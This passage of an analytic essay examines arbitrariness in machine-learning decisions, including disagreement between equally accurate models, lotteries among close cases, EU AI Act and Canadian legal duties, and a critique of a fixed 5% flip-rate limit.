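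Black and colleagues support their concern by citing the large differences between the credit scores that American bureaus give the same person. But they assume the bureaus have similar information, which is not always true, so the choice of model may explain only part of these differences.

### Exclusion by every lender

Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, deny that one arbitrary decision by a lender or employer normally wrongs the person it affects. They consider several meanings of "arbitrary" and settle on one in which the lender's method does not serve the lender's own aims as well as it could. The applicant's complaint is then that the lender owes it to her to pursue its profits efficiently. They see no reason to think that lenders have such a duty.

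Creel and Hellman do think arbitrariness can matter for other reasons. An employer who announces criteria and then ignores them may wrong an applicant who relied on them. Criminal courts have a special duty to be accurate. But Creel and Hellman worry most about a person whom the same system excludes everywhere. They report that more than a third of the 100 largest American companies use the same provider, HireVue, to screen job applicants. Even competing systems can make the same mistakes if they are trained on the same data.

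An applicant's chance of being rejected by every lender can depend heavily on whether the lenders share a model. Suppose 30% of equally accurate models would reject an applicant who tries five lenders. If all five use the same model, picked at random from these, there is a 30% chance that every lender rejects her. If each lender picks its own model independently, the chance is 0.3⁵, or about one in 400. The expected number of rejections is 1.5 in both cases, so we could not tell them apart by measuring individual flip rates.

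Black and colleagues reply that American credit law seems designed to prevent arbitrary decisions by a single lender, even when the applicant could borrow elsewhere. For example, lenders must explain a refusal. Creel and Hellman give other reasons for that duty: it can expose illegal grounds such as race, help people qualify next time, and let them correct wrong data. The duty to explain therefore doesn't settle whether the law is meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. A lender can explain that an applicant's income was too low without justifying a model that gives income so much weight.

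Creel and Hellman make a good case about a single lender in a competitive market, but many of the decisions in the earlier sections leave people with few or no alternatives. A prisoner cannot apply to a second parole board, and a patient who needs a liver usually depends on one allocation system. By Creel and Hellman's own reasoning, arbitrariness in those systems needs a justification. Input errors can also exclude people widely. If a credit bureau puts a stranger's debt in someone's file, the error may reach every lender that uses that bureau, even if each lender has its own model.

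### Lotteries among close cases

Creel and Hellman recommend drawing a model at random for each decision. They imagine 1,000 job applicants, ten of them qualified. One model finds all the qualified applicants except Juan, and another finds all except Alice. If every employer uses the first model, Juan never gets an interview. With random draws, Juan and Alice each sometimes get one, and employers lose nothing because both models make one mistake.

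Random draws help only people on whom the models disagree. They don't help someone like Ben in the earlier lender example, whom every model rejects. Disagreement may also be rare when the models are trained on the same records, as with the Catalan prison scores.

The 2024 paper *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* makes a broader case for randomization, based on the philosopher John Broome's account of fairness. It argues that several people can have a claim to something that only one can receive. A lottery respects the losers' claims by giving each of them a chance, whereas a fixed ranking gives them none.

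Measurement noise strengthens this argument in close cases. Suppose two patients waiting for a liver have true MELD scores of 22.75 and 22.50, and the noise in each measured score has a standard deviation of 0.76. If the hospital ranks them by one unrounded measurement each, the less ill patient comes first 41% of the time, so the ranking is already close to an undisclosed lottery.

A deliberate lottery adds to the loss because scores near the threshold still contain some information. If an organisation draws lots among everyone whose measured score is within w points of the threshold, half of them get a different decision from the one their score would have given. The extra loss is g × k × w²/2. At the hospital, a lottery among the roughly 75 patients within 2.5 points of the threshold would add about £940 a year to the £3,750 that noise already costs. Extending it to everyone within 5 points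 would double the original loss. A lottery therefore makes sense only in a narrow range, and it creates a new boundary at each end of that range.

Broome's argument applies to scarce goods, and freedom is not scarce, because a court can release one defendant without detaining another. When a court cannot tell whether a defendant is dangerous, a rule that favours the defendant, like the lowest-risk policy proposed for Catalan prisons, seems easier to justify than a coin toss.

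Lay people surveyed in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) also strongly disliked using a lottery to deal with conflicting models. They were comfortable with a more complex model, such as one that combines several others. The paper suggests that machine learning may make people expect a way to find the best allocation, so that chance seems too crude.

The participants had not just been refused a job or a loan by a model, and they might change their minds if they knew more about how models make mistakes. But the survey points to a conflict. If every employer adopted the same combined model, they would be using the method that people find more acceptable, but they would also all reject the same applicants.

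### What the law requires

Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, argue that the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to report how well those systems perform for specific individuals, and that disagreement between equally accurate models is a suitable measure of this. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education and access to essential services, as well as some medical devices.

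Frohnapfel and colleagues propose a conflict ratio, the share of models that disagree with the majority about a person. It is 0 if all the models agree and 0.5 if they split evenly. Developers would give hospitals or employers a tool that calculates the ratio for each new person, and staff would look more closely at cases with a high ratio. Frohnapfel and colleagues acknowledge that the Act does not currently require hospitals or employers to do this.

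The official text is weaker than Frohnapfel and colleagues' argument suggests. The European Commission's *Annex 4* requires the technical documentation to cover "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups of persons". *Article 13* requires similar information in the instructions for users, but only "when appropriate". Frohnapfel and colleagues leave out the words "or groups of persons" when they quote these passages. Under the full wording, a developer could plausibly comply by reporting accuracy for women, men and different age groups, without calculating anything for individuals.

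Article 13 may offer a better argument about noisy inputs, because it requires the instructions to describe known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect a system's accuracy. Ordinary laboratory error and late records seem to fit that description, although no court has had to decide this.

These duties do not apply yet. Frohnapfel and colleagues give a starting date of 2 August 2026, which the EU has since postponed. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* records final approval of the change on 29 June 2026, and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that it took effect on 27 July. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives two dates:

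- **2 December 2027** for listed uses such as hiring and education
- **2 August 2028** for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Even then, the Act will not set a maximum flip rate. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art. Using conflict ratios would also require a standard for choosing which models to compare. In one experiment, Frohnapfel and colleagues included models up to ten percentage points less accurate than the best, which was 77.6% accurate. Few developers would consider a model with 68% accuracy as good as the best one, and a stricter standard could give quite different ratios.

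Canadian law may offer another way to judge how much instability is acceptable. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical employer in Ontario with two hiring models that are equally accurate and equally fair to groups on average. The models recommend the same candidates from the majority but different candidates from an ethnic minority, and a rejected minority candidate sues.

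Canadian courts would ask whether the candidate has a protected characteristic, whether they suffered an adverse impact, and whether the characteristic was a factor in it. Ganesh and colleagues argue that unpredictability is itself an adverse impact, because minority candidates are less able to judge which jobs to apply for, and advice on how to improve may be useless after the next model update. If a court agreed, the employer could still try to justify the practice.

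The evidence comes from 2,779 applications to Canadian companies, reported in a survey of software developers. Models that predicted whether these applications would succeed disagreed more about women than about men. This supports the idea that arbitrariness can affect groups unequally, but the imagined lawsuit is about race, which the experiment did not test.

A more basic objection is that stability can hide worse discrimination. If every model rejected all women, their decisions about women would be consistent, and a court that looked only at arbitrariness would find nothing wrong. Courts would therefore need to look at selection and error rates alongside flip rates. Methods that correct disparities between groups can also increase disagreement about individuals, so an employer could face conflicting pressures. *Individual Arbitrariness and Group Fairness* proposes a way to combine models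 that makes predictions more consistent after such a correction.

Black and colleagues explain that under American credit law, a lender may be liable if its model disadvantages a protected group and another method would meet the same business need with less disparity. This gives lenders a reason to search for equally accurate models with less disparity between groups, but it does not protect an individual applicant merely for being close to the threshold.

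### Why 5% cannot suit every decision

*RISED* sets a limit of 5% on the average flip rate. That number is probably a convention, like the 5% level in statistical tests, since nobody appears to have derived it from harm to patients, biological variation or a legal duty. A fixed limit is easy to check and would catch some very unstable models, but the same limit can mean very different things in different systems.

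The acceptable level of instability depends first on what the auditor counts. A system with a flip rate of 2% measured against the true value would have a rate of nearly 10% if the auditor instead counted every case where a flip is possible within a 95% range.

The share of people selected also matters, and the 5% test doesn't account for it. Suppose a university admits 4% of applicants and noise changes 3% of its decisions, which passes the test. If the number of places is fixed, half of those changes take a place away from someone, so 1.5% of all applicants lose one, or 38% of the people who should have been admitted. If a statin rule that covers 40% of patients had the same flip rate, and half of its flips also excluded someone, it would wrongly leave out fewer than 4% of those who should qualify.

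A developer can also pass a stability test by moving the threshold to a score that few people have, or even by rejecting everyone, since no decision would then flip. In the *RISED* experiment, the hospital readmission model's threshold probably ended up at such a score by accident.

How much instability is acceptable also depends on the consequences of a flip. In the example of blood tests for hip and knee patients, if noise in the predicted risk has a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, 50 flips among 1,000 patients would be about as bad as six unnecessary sets of tests. Fifty flips among 1,000 parole decisions might keep 25 people in prison who should have been released, and release 25 who should have stayed. The blood-test system hardly needs improvement, even at the 5% limit, while the parole system would be hard to defend at 1%.

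For statins and other treatments whose benefits and harms fall on the same patient, limiting total loss seems more sensible than limiting flips. For parole or liver transplants, it makes more sense to limit each person's chance of a flip. Better measurements alone cannot meet such a limit, because they do not help someone exactly at the threshold. An organisation that promised to keep everyone's chance of a flip to 20% or less would have to stop deciding some cases automatically (126 in the hospital example) and find another fair way to decide them.
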